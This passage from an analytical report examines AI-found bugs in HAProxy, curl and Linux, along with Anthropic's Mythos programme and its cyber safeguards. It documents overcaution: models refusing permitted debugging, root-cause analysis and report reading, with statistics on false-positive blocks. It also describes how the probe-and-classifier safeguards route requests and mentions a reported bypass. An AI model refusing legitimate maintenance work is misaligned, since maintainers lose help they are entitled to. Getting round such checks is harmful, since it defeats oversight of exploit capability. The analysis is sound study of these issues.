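The kernel's security team will delay a finished fix by up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Greg Dahlman reminded the list that the limit for issues sent to the related private lists was already 14 days. OpenStack allowed up to 90 days. A bug with a 10% weekly chance of rediscovery would probably stay secret through a kernel embargo, but probably not through a 90-day OpenStack embargo. Tarreau's first premise is therefore a strong argument against a 90-day embargo, but it works against a week's delay only for bugs that are quite easy to find.

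Tarreau thought the model's strength made little difference, because a determined person could run a small model several times and guide it to investigate further. That is plausible for many bugs. But in November he wondered whether anyone would ever have found a few of HAProxy's deepest bugs without tools like Claude Mythos. If he was right to wonder, at least those bugs would have been hard to find with a small model, and a short embargo on them would have done little harm.

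Stanley had also worried that a developer who asks a chatbot about a secret bug might reveal it to other users. In a follow-up message, Stanley passed on a colleague's estimate that new data took about six months to reach a public model, much longer than any of the project's embargoes. But Stanley doubted that every service was that slow or would remain so.

Tarreau wrote that bigger models merely find bugs faster, and that speed matters only to defenders because an attacker needs only one success. This holds for an attacker who wants any way into a system and can wait for whichever bug turns up. But an attacker who wants to use a particular bug under embargo has to find it, work out how to exploit it and reach a victim before the fix arrives, so speed matters to both sides. Duplicate reports show that others can find a bug, but not how many of those others are criminals, because the reports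 come from people who report what they find.

The argument is weakest in its last step. Holding back a fix leaves users exposed, but publishing it also puts them at risk, because anyone can read the change and work out what was wrong. Users are safe only after they install the new version, and most Linux users first have to wait for their distribution to package it. Releasing at once is better only if the risk from publishing is smaller than the risk from waiting.

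Jefftk's kernel example shows that a public fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Hyunwoo Kim had noticed that the repairs for an earlier kernel flaw, called Copy Fail, were insufficient. He followed the usual practice, posting a fix publicly without explaining its importance and telling only a closed list of security engineers what it was for. Somebody else noticed the change, understood it and published the details, which ended the embargo. The flaw was rediscovered within hours, so neither secrecy nor a discreet public fix protected it for long. Jefftk favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, which seems the best conclusion to draw from this case.

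Other reasons to handle bugs openly do not depend on attackers. Stanley said that so many reports were arriving that handling them in private led to more accidental leaks, and that more people could help with public ones. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained in May that reporters on a private list cannot see what others have already sent, so maintainers spend their time on duplicates and on pointing people to fixes they merged weeks earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* quotes him as calling AI-found bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". "By definition" is an exaggeration, but his complaint about duplicates holds even if no attacker finds the same bug.

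Projects that handle bugs openly may receive fewer reports. ROI AI was disappointed when OpenStack made one of its serious findings public, and wrote that it would not have reported the bug had it known this would happen. ROI AI is only one commercial reporter, and somebody else might have found the bug anyway. Stanley eventually recommended avoiding embargoes unless they are necessary, and being careful about using public AI services while one is in force.

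### Fixing quietly

Tarreau himself removes unneeded details from the commit message, the explanation that accompanies each change to the code, then merges the fix and issues a release. Readers can see what changed in the code, but he doesn't tell them how to exploit the bug.

Yves-Alexis Perez, who works on Debian, objected on 15 May that short messages also hide security fixes from the people who have to pass them on to users. He wrote that Debian's developers do not have time to study every change in every project, and that without a warning they "definitely miss things here and there".

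This is a serious objection, because attackers have a much better reason to study every change than Debian's volunteers do, and AI makes it easy. Jefftk gave Kim's fix to three AI models and asked whether it looked like a security patch. With the commit message, all three identified it as one. With only the changed lines, one rated this certain, one probable and one improbable. He ran each test once and did not try any harmless changes for comparison, so the models might have flagged those too. Still, if two of the three models flag the fix without any message, a shorter message gives only modest protection.

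Leaving out details is also hard to reconcile with HAProxy's rule that each message must explain the problem to whoever backports the fix. Tarreau does not say which details he considers unneeded. A reasonable compromise would be to describe the programming mistake in full and leave out how an attacker could trigger it, but Debian's developers would still have to work out for themselves that the fix was urgent.

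The method works better for HAProxy than for the kernel. HAProxy's team can publish a fix and a release almost together, as it did in March, when the release came a day after the fix for Spagnuolo's bug. Anyone who installs HAProxy's own releases can then update immediately. Most people get their kernel from a distribution, so a kernel fix may be public for some time before they can install it. The kernel's rules still allow a short delay for testing and coordinated releases, the part of an embargo that rediscovery undermines least.

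Another participant wondered whether projects would give up releases and tell everyone to run the latest development code, which would eliminate backporting. Tarreau thought this would cause more problems than it solved, because stable branches let developers take risks in the development version. Without them, every change would have to be safe enough for everyone to run immediately. Somebody therefore still has to adapt each of his quick fixes to several older versions.

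Kroah-Hartman offered Perez a different remedy, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. It will require many open-source projects to report the security problems they have fixed, and distributions will be able to follow those reports instead of guessing from commit messages. Manufacturers had to start reporting in September 2026, but Kroah-Hartman expected only "a slow trickle" from them. He was counting on the reporting duty for organisations that look after open-source projects, which does not begin until December 2027.

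## Spring and summer 2026: what Claude Mythos found in HAProxy

On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before Tarreau proposed his new rules for kernel bug reports, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the Claude Mythos line. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. HAProxy's developers have seen what Mythos finds in their code only through other people. A colleague of Tarreau's gave them checked findings with patches, and they later obtained two batches of raw reports, which they could barely use.

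### Project Glasswing

Anthropic was worried mainly about exploits, the working attacks that turn a bug into stolen data or control of a machine. The research group Epoch AI explains that an attacker must be able both to find a weakness and to build an exploit for it. Earlier models were already good at finding bugs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested exploit-building on vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training also set Mythos Preview to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

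*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the primary reasons for the restricted release. Outside tests support its account of the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen benchmarks and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploit development.

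Maintainers mostly want help with finding and fixing bugs, but Anthropic was keeping the model from them because it could also exploit bugs, which they did not need. Anthropic could not easily offer one ability without the other, because Carlini and colleagues write that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting. For HAProxy, there is little difference between proving a bug and exploiting it anyway. A request that crashes the load balancer proves that a bug exists, and an attacker can send the same request to take a website offline.

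Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

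On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more participants, which would bring the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and 200 participants would be at most 0.1% of that number.

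Participants could scan open-source code as well as their own, so a company that relied on HAProxy could run Mythos on it while Tarreau, its lead developer, could not. The Linux Foundation had given him a six-month Claude subscription, but it did not include Mythos, and his requests to contacts at Anthropic were unsuccessful. Stenberg had similar trouble with curl. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, offered him access and he signed the contract, but after waiting for weeks he accepted an offer to have somebody else run the model for him. Anthropic replaced these arrangements with tiers of access in October.

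### The colleague's analysis

Tarreau writes on HAProxy Technologies' blog that a trusted colleague with access to Mythos analysed HAProxy "a few months ago", checked the findings and wrote patches. Tarreau was "genuinely impressed by the depth and complexity" of a few of the bugs, and the experience gave him confidence in what the model can do when a competent person uses it.

He doesn't describe any of these bugs, but one that Carlini and colleagues published gives an idea of how subtle such a bug can be. When two computers exchange data, the receiver confirms which ranges of bytes have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, checked where a confirmed range ended but not where it began. That mistake was normally harmless, but code elsewhere would crash the machine if a single confirmation removed the only gap from the list and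 also added a new one. This looked impossible, because the confirmed range would have to begin both below the gap and above everything confirmed so far.

But byte positions are 32-bit numbers that wrap round, like a car's odometer. If an attacker chose a starting position about two billion away from the real data, the arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true. The flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. A reviewer looking at either mistake alone could reasonably have judged it harmless.

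However, people have found subtle bugs in HAProxy without Mythos. Martino Spagnuolo, who publishes as r3verii, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, when he found the HTTP/3 flaw he reported in March, three weeks before the Mythos announcement. The flaw also depended on a rare sequence of events that each part of the program handled plausibly. Tarreau may be right that nobody would have found his colleague's bugs without AI, but finding them may not have required Mythos.

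Tarreau does not say how many bugs the colleague found, how many of the model's findings were false, or how long the checking took. Outsiders cannot look the bugs up either. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of vulnerabilities it has reported to open-source projects. On 2 November, its lists of public advisories included advisories for the web server nginx but none for HAProxy. HAProxy's absence is not evidence against Tarreau's account, because the lists include only findings that Anthropic itself reported and that have a published identifier.

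### Two batches of 30 to 50 entries

HAProxy's team eventually obtained two batches of Mythos findings about its program, each with 30 to 50 entries. Tarreau says getting them took "extraordinary effort" and working through them took far more. He also learned from the findings that people he didn't know about had been running the model on HAProxy.

The entries were very long paragraphs, each on a single line. Most of what a developer needs was missing.

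| Missing from the entries | What this costs the developer |
|---|---|
| Code excerpts | He has to find the lines that the text refers to, and may pick the wrong ones |
| A clear explanation | He has to work out which events trigger the bug before he can judge whether they can happen |
| The version tested | He cannot tell whether a bug that fails to appear was fixed since or never existed |
| A reproducer | He has no quick proof that the bug is real, that a fix works or that an older branch needs it |
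| A proposed fix | He has to write one himself |

The reports included neither the HAProxy version nor a reproducer, and each omission made the other harder to work around. A developer who has both can build that version, run the reproducer and often settle the question in minutes. If he has only the reproducer and it doesn't trigger the bug, he can try other versions until it does. With neither, he has to search the current code for a mistake that may have been fixed months ago. HAProxy's team had to guess by trial and error which version the reports were about.

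The lack of proposed fixes was probably the smallest problem. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that a bug is usually quick to fix once somebody has confirmed it. But Tarreau wants a proposed fix partly to test whether the finding is real. He says writing fixes "really sorts them out", meaning the false positives, presumably because whoever writes the fix has to say exactly which line is wrong and what it should do instead.

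Tarreau blames Anthropic for the state of the reports and doubts that the company knows how developers work. Anthropic's stated procedure, however, is close to what he asks for. In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that it or an outside security firm reproduces each bug, checks whether a fix already exists and then writes a detailed report. Carlini and colleagues' search method would also have given HAProxy more than it received. They let the model run the program to test for suspected bugs, then have it write a bug report with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce the problem.

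So either the batches never went through this procedure, or somebody removed most of the useful material before passing them on. A Glasswing participant may have produced them for its own use. Anthropic also sends maintainers unchecked findings when they ask for them, and had reported 1,129 bugs this way by 22 May. HAProxy's team had been asking for results, so it may have received somebody's working notes. Tarreau does not say who made the batches, so it is unclear how much Anthropic is to blame.

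### Opus 4.8 as an interpreter

The team could not query Mythos, so it asked Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model it could use, to work out what each entry meant and propose a fix. Tarreau says this "worked reasonably well", but it had two limits.

One problem was the lack of reproducers. Opus could propose a plausible patch for a plausible bug, but the developers had no easy way to tell whether the bug was real or whether the patch did anything.

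The other limit was lost context. While a model searches a program, it can draw on the files it has read, the output of its tests and the explanations it has ruled out. A report entry is a short extract from this. Opus had only the extract and the source code, and could not reconstruct every interaction that had led Mythos to its conclusion. This hardly matters for a simple bug, because the mistake is visible in the code, but it matters most for the deep bugs that make Mythos worth using. If a report on the OpenBSD bug had left out the wrap-around, it would have described something impossible, and a careful reader would have closed it as false.

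For this reason Tarreau wants the model that finds a bug to propose several fixes in the same session, while it still has the context. This would improve the reports and might not cost much more, since the model has already read the code.

The team merged about a third of the fixes that Opus proposed, after reworking them to suit the project's standards and long-term plans. The two batches had 30 to 50 entries each, or 60 to 100 in total, so the team merged about 20 to 33 fixes if every entry led to exactly one proposed fix, and fewer if some entries led to none.

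The one-third figure does not show how often Mythos was right. The developers may have rejected a fix because it was a poor fix for a real bug, because the bug was too unlikely to be worth a change, or because they had already corrected it in a newer version. Some of the merged fixes may repair things that nobody can trigger, as the fix for CVE-2026-55204 may have done. The figure also reflects the combined work of two models and a team of developers, so it does not measure how well the first model did.

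Anthropic's dashboard gives a much higher figure. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models and judged 94.2% of them valid. But "valid" includes bugs already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. A batch could therefore be 94% valid and still lead to fixes for only a third of its entries. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

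### The same model, with and without the human work

Both sets of findings came from the Mythos line and concerned HAProxy. The colleague had validated the bugs and written patches, but whoever made the batches had left out even the version number. Tarreau concludes that the trouble with AI bug reports is "not an LLM problem at all", and on the whole the two cases support him. A model that can find deep bugs in HAProxy can also record which version it is reading if somebody asks it to, and the kernel's instructions for AI assistants now require this.

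The comparison is imperfect, though, because Tarreau saw only the findings that his colleague had kept, and the raw output may have looked just like the batches. The two searches may also have used different versions of Mythos or different instructions. If HAProxy had already fixed the colleague's bugs, the later searches may have had only lesser ones left to find. The account comes from one maintainer of one project, who had decided not to renew his Claude subscription when he wrote it and has not published a list of the findings. A more convincing test would be to send one batch back to its makers, have them add the missing parts, and count how many more fixes the team merged.

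The colleague also spared Tarreau the work of sorting through raw findings. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Fewer than one finding in twenty became a report. A maintainer who receives a raw batch has to do all of this sorting.

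### Mythos reports to other projects

curl's first Mythos report, which arrived on 6 May, was much better written than HAProxy's batches. Only one of its five "confirmed" vulnerabilities survived the team's review, but the report also contained about twenty ordinary bugs, which Stenberg said were "described and explained very nicely", with barely any false positives. Like Tarreau, he had not run the model himself, so lack of access does not by itself produce unusable reports.

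Stenberg was less impressed by Mythos. He wrote that the hype around it was "primarily marketing" and that he saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he acknowledged that this made the comparison unfair, since the easier bugs were gone when Mythos arrived.

The scan's method is another reason not to judge the model by this scan. According to the report's method note, copies of the model read curl's files in parallel, and the main session then rechecked each finding against the source code. The note does not mention running curl. Carlini and colleagues had the model run each program and experiment with it, which is a better way to find bugs that depend on an unusual sequence of events.

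The scan missed some vulnerabilities. AISLE (2026), which sells a competing analyser, notes that the curl project announced a record 18 vulnerabilities with its next release. Only one was the vulnerability from the Mythos report. That report was less than two months old, so most of the others had probably been in the code that Mythos scanned.

Something similar happened in August, when Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl. A day later he gave the score as 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE. Fort (2026) reproduces both posts in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* and says that six of the 29 reports became CVEs. Fort has an obvious interest in the comparison, but the score comes from Stenberg.

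In September, a researcher at Anthropic reported a high-severity flaw in curl. The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) identifies it as a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, said the project had moved its next release forward by a few weeks because of it.

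In his *Daniel's week* email of 14 November 2026, Stenberg gave this discovery as his reason for joining Anthropic's scanning programme, but he did not say which model had found the flaw. If it was Mythos, the empty result in August meant only that one way of using the model had stopped finding flaws. Either way, "no more findings" from any of these tools does not mean that the code is clean.

Organisations that ran Mythos on their own code reported better results. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

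Anthropic chose these examples, so they are probably favorable, but they fit Tarreau's explanation. Mozilla and Cloudflare could ask the model for a missing detail, run it again on a doubtful finding and assign paid staff to the fixes, while HAProxy's developers had only two files of text and no way to ask questions.

Volunteer projects had trouble even with carefully prepared reports. Anthropic said several maintainers had told it they were severely short of capacity, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the results, objecting that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details.

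Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed bugs. In the meantime, it publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of fingerprint of the text. When the details come out, anyone can check that they match the hash and so were not written afterwards. This proves when Anthropic had the description, but not that the bug is real or that a maintainer could use the report. Tarreau's complaint is about the reports' usefulness, which only the people who receive them can judge.

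By November, Anthropic's reports included more of what he wanted. Its scanner sent curl 45 findings, each with a reproducer and many with a patch. Stenberg wrote that some patches were almost exactly right, but that more often someone on his team had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the findings arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

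## Summer and autumn 2026: models that refuse to work on bugs

Tarreau could not get access to Claude Mythos, but in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but it has cyber safeguards, which are automatic checks that stop a model from doing work classed as risky for computer security. These checks interrupted Tarreau so often that he considered Fable unusable for work on a program like HAProxy.

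### How the checks work

The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's technical report on a model released after Fable 5, describes a two-stage check. First, a probe monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the probe flags something, a second AI model, called a classifier, examines the exchange, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks it. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, with extra weight on long tasks that a model carries out largely by itself, because such tasks are open to widespread abuse. A maintainer who leaves a model to search for bugs for an hour is also running a long, largely independent task.

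According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A maintainer who types only "please fix this" can therefore be blocked if a stranger's bug report is full of talk about attacks.

When the classifier blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, normally answers instead. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Opus 4.8 has its own checks and may also block the request. Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests, so some refusals come from the model rather than the classifier.

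The switch leaves a bug hunter with a much less capable model. Anthropic tested its models, with the safeguards off, on several hundred entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.8 found at least a crash in 38.5% of them, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

### Prohibited and dual-use work

A capability is dual-use if it helps both attackers and defenders. Almost everything in computer security is dual-use to some degree, so Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

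| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's checks should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, data theft, denial of service | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
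| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing vulnerabilities that somebody has already identified | Allow |

Prohibited work helps attackers far more than defenders. Many security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* therefore lets vetted users apply to have the blocks on dual-use work lifted, but prohibited work stays blocked for them too.

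HAProxy does not fit these categories well, because its reproducers often also work as attacks. The request to the model may look much the same whether the user wants to run the reproducer against a test copy on a laptop, which is debugging and on the benign list, or send it to somebody's website, which is denial of service and on the prohibited list.

### Why Anthropic blocks so much

Anthropic's main reason is the model's skill at building exploits, which was also why it restricted Mythos Preview. Criminals who could profit from that skill have a strong motive to get past the checks. The company therefore added what it calls a safety margin, in which the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. The margin is also there so that someone who tricks the checks slightly will usually reach only the harmless work inside it, not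 the dangerous work.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, partly because it wanted to release the model quickly. Its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledges that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, as saying that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch.

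Three days later the US government put export controls on both new models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. This gave Anthropic another reason to be strict. It could not check its users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everybody. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and concludes that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic trained the new classifier to block that work anyway, and admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks".

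So Anthropic knowingly blocked work that it considered harmless. Tarreau suspects an "ideological bias", but the company's incentives explain its behaviour at least as well. Its best public model had been off the market for almost three weeks because of one reported gap in the safeguards, whereas the company loses a subscription when a frustrated maintainer gives up.

Anthropic acknowledged this in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published in October, where it describes its generally available models as having "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work". It adds that it is still trying to reduce false positives for secure coding, meaning harmless requests that the safeguards block.

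### From Fable 5 to Opus 5.5

Tarreau writes on HAProxy Technologies' blog that Fable 5's safeguards "trigger constantly". He could not use it to scan code for security problems or even read a security report, because it refused at once and tried to hand over to Opus 4.8. He guessed that the word "bug" and some code in C, the language of HAProxy and the Linux kernel, were enough to trigger the safeguards.

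His guess is probably too simple, since the system Anthropic describes does not work from a list of words. But his experience is believable. Fable was available for only three days before the suspension, so he probably tested mostly against the stricter classifier of July. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, people who use the model even for routine security work "should expect high fallback rates".

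Tarreau complained that Fable would not scan HAProxy for vulnerabilities, but this was roughly what Anthropic intended, because it meant its checks to block much of this work. He also complained that Fable would not read a report when he was trying to fix the bug it described. That refusal was a mistake by Anthropic's own standards, because its list of benign uses includes fixing a vulnerability that somebody has already identified.

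Tarreau liked the next models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, much better. He compares them to a skilful colleague he can give long and complex tasks. Anthropic had changed its checks as well as the model. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the checks on Opus 5 allow it to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of binaries (compiled programs without their source code). Anthropic expected these checks to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's.

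Anthropic could do this because Opus 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. It was almost as good at finding bugs, producing a crash in 79.4% of the same open-source targets. That seems inconsistent with the rules for Fable, which was supposed to withhold any vulnerability that other public models could not find. With Opus 5, Anthropic gave the public nearly all of Mythos 5's ability to find bugs in source code and relied on the model's weaker exploit writing to limit the danger.

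Tarreau confirms that the new models could find bugs in HAProxy and occasionally produced a working reproducer. But he says the checks still intervened too often to be reliable, and the refusals were inconsistent. He was most annoyed that the models often refused to study the root cause of a bug when he already had a reproducer for it. Finding the cause of a known crash is ordinary debugging, and Anthropic even advertised Opus 5 with an example of it. The model found the root cause of a real bug in an open-source package manager and fixed a case that the community's patch had missed.

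### Other users' reports

Others had complained about these checks before Fable existed. In April 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Claude Code was blocking Tim Becker and other security researchers, and that earlier material in a conversation could cause it to reject a harmless follow-up. Becker was developing exploits, which the checks were designed to detect.

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, complained to CSO that in his first tests of Fable 5, routine work such as investigating break-ins went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic lists incident response as benign.

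The closest match to Tarreau's case comes from Sebastian van de Meer, a German administrator and security researcher. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), he describes how Opus 5.5 stopped in the middle of a session in September. It had also stopped several times while he was tracing a bug in the part of the FreeBSD operating system that loads programs, though he had no attack in mind. According to the notice he received, the safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work".

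Unlike Tarreau, van de Meer thinks the checks are right. He writes that he would have been more worried if they did not exist, and he applied for an exemption the same day. People who were never blocked rarely write about it, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the problem is. But two people who debug low-level system software had the same trouble with the same model, so the cause probably wasn't specific to HAProxy.

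### How often the checks are wrong

Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure counts every switch to the weaker model, including justified ones, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. The figure also includes biology and chemistry blocks and predates the stricter classifier.

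If the checks on Opus 5 intervene 85% less often, the same limit falls to about 0.75% of sessions. Anthropic reports that the checks on the later Fable 5.1 produce fewer false positives than those on Fable 5 did at launch, but block more often than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic's billing rules also imply that its safeguards have a higher false-positive rate for computer security than for some other categories, though they don't give the rate. Because some people probe the safeguards on purpose, the company charges for certain requests even if the system blocks them before the model has answered. It does so only in the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Those are biology, distillation (copying a model's abilities into another model) and the development of large language models, but not computer security.

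Even if a check blocks only a small share of honest sessions, most of the sessions it blocks can be honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 sessions are hostile, and that the check blocks 95% of the hostile sessions and 5% of the honest ones. It then blocks 95 hostile sessions and 4,995 honest ones, so about 98% of the blocked sessions are honest. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

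| Invented case | Hostile sessions blocked | Honest sessions blocked | Share of blocks that fall on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 95 | 4,995 | 98% |
| The check catches every hostile session | 100 | 4,995 | 98% |
| Ten times as many sessions are hostile | 950 | 4,950 | 84% |
| The check blocks only 0.5% of honest sessions | 95 | About 500 | 84% |

Catching more attackers hardly changes the share of blocks that fall on them, because there are so few attackers. Blocking fewer honest users helps much more, but for half of the blocks to fall on attackers, the check would have to block fewer than one honest session in a thousand. Improving one error rate without worsening the other is also hard. In Anthropic's tests on security tasks in Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate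 ones.

The 98% does not prove that the check is bad. In the example, it blocks about 53 honest sessions for every hostile one. If each honest user loses ten minutes, they lose about nine hours in total for each hostile session stopped. That is a small loss if the attacker would have shut down a hospital, and a large one if he can get the same help from another company's model an hour later.

The average also doesn't show which users the checks affect most. If 2% of all sessions involved low-level security work, a check could block every one of them and still trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Tarreau's "constantly" and Anthropic's "less than 5%" can therefore both be true. Most users write web pages and spreadsheets and never notice the checks, while the few who maintain load balancers and kernels run into them all day. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the rate for people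 who debug C programs.

### What developers need

Tarreau lists the tasks that he and other maintainers want a model to do, then those they do not need it for. The second list is mostly attacks: writing weaponised exploits, breaking into running systems and moving from one component to the next, gaining extra privileges, stealing confidential data and tampering with data. Anthropic classes all of these as prohibited or high-risk.

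His first list is close to what Anthropic says it allows. The right-hand column below is based on the rules for generally available models in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026.

| What developers need | Anthropic's stated rule |
|---|---|
| Scan particular areas of their own code for bugs | Allowed |
| Write a reproducer that triggers each bug in unmodified code | Unclear, since the checks may interrupt "exploit validation" |
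| Write one or more fixes in the same session | Allowed for known issues |
| Discard false positives | Allowed, as far as it is part of secure code review |
| Test that the fix breaks nothing, and look for similar bugs | Allowed |

So Tarreau and Anthropic mostly agree about where the line should be. They mainly disagree about whether the checks follow it, and Tarreau's evidence on this is better than the company's stated intentions, because he reports what happened when he tried the models. He exaggerates when he writes that the safeguards stop maintainers "at step one". That was true of Fable 5, but by his own account Opus 5 and 5.5 can find bugs.

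The main dispute is over the reproducer. Without it, as with the Mythos batches, the rest of the list becomes guesswork. But to find one, a model keeps trying inputs until a network program crashes, and a classifier may mistake that for preparing an attack.

### Should the safeguards stop when the source code is provided?

Tarreau proposes that, at the very least, the safeguards should not trigger while the model is working on code whose source the user has provided. He finds it absurd that a model can write a fix, compile it to test it and then respond that it is not allowed to attack the code.

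The rule has some basis, since Anthropic itself treats source code more leniently than binaries because it associates scanning binaries more with malicious actors. This makes sense for commercial software, where the company that wrote a closed program has the source code and an outsider usually has only the binary. Having the source is therefore decent evidence that the user is entitled to work on the program.

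For open-source software, it is no evidence. Anyone can download HAProxy's source code in a few seconds, including people who want to attack a website that runs behind HAProxy. Tarreau's rule would therefore be weakest for the programs he maintains.

ExploitGym, a public test of whether AI models can write exploits, contains 869 real vulnerabilities, including 186 in the Linux kernel. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable source code and an input that triggers the bug, and has to turn them into an exploit that runs unauthorised code and reads a secret. Under Tarreau's rule, the safeguards would not intervene in any of these tasks, because the model always has the source code.

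The test also shows why a reproducer can make a classifier more likely to flag a request. A developer fixing a memory error and an attacker trying to exploit it both start by running the crashing input, looking at which part of memory it damages and tracing the damage back to the faulty line. The developer then corrects the line, while the attacker tries to control what gets written.

Turning a crash into an exploit is also no longer rare. In another of Anthropic's tests, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of its protections removed, and had 250 attempts each. Opus 4.8 produced 22 working exploits, Opus 5 produced 131 and Mythos 5 produced 221. The switch to Opus 4.8 is easier to understand given these results, since it was the least able of the three to turn a crash into an exploit.

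Tarreau argues, more radically, that even refusing offensive tasks is short-sighted. Software gets fixed, he writes, so eventually there will be nothing left to attack. This assumes that developers fix bugs faster than they and their AI tools introduce new ones, and that users install the fixes. Neither is certain, and even if he is right in the long run, attackers can do a lot of harm in the meantime.

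These objections don't defeat a narrower rule. If the user has provided the source code, the safeguards could allow everything up to crashing a local copy, as well as finding the cause, fixing the bug and testing. They would intervene when the model starts trying to take control of the program or working on someone else's running system. Anthropic's test of its models on open-source programs already uses such a scale, from 0.2 for a crash to 1.0 for full control over what the program does next. The company regards scores above 0.4 as signs of more serious risk.

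This rule would still help some attackers, because a crash is often all the harm a bug in HAProxy can do. How much it would help them depends on the bug. Anthropic reasons that if many available models can find a vulnerability, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. That reasoning applies to most of the bugs Tarreau deals with, including any that freely downloadable models without such safeguards can find, but not to the few very deep bugs that impressed him in his colleague's analysis, which are the kind Anthropic most wants to keep from attackers.

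The case that annoyed Tarreau most is easier, at least for bugs that can only crash the program. If a model refuses to study the cause of such a bug, the maintainer loses help with the fix, while an attacker who already has a working reproducer can still crash the program.

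## October 2026: verified access and a free scanner for open-source projects

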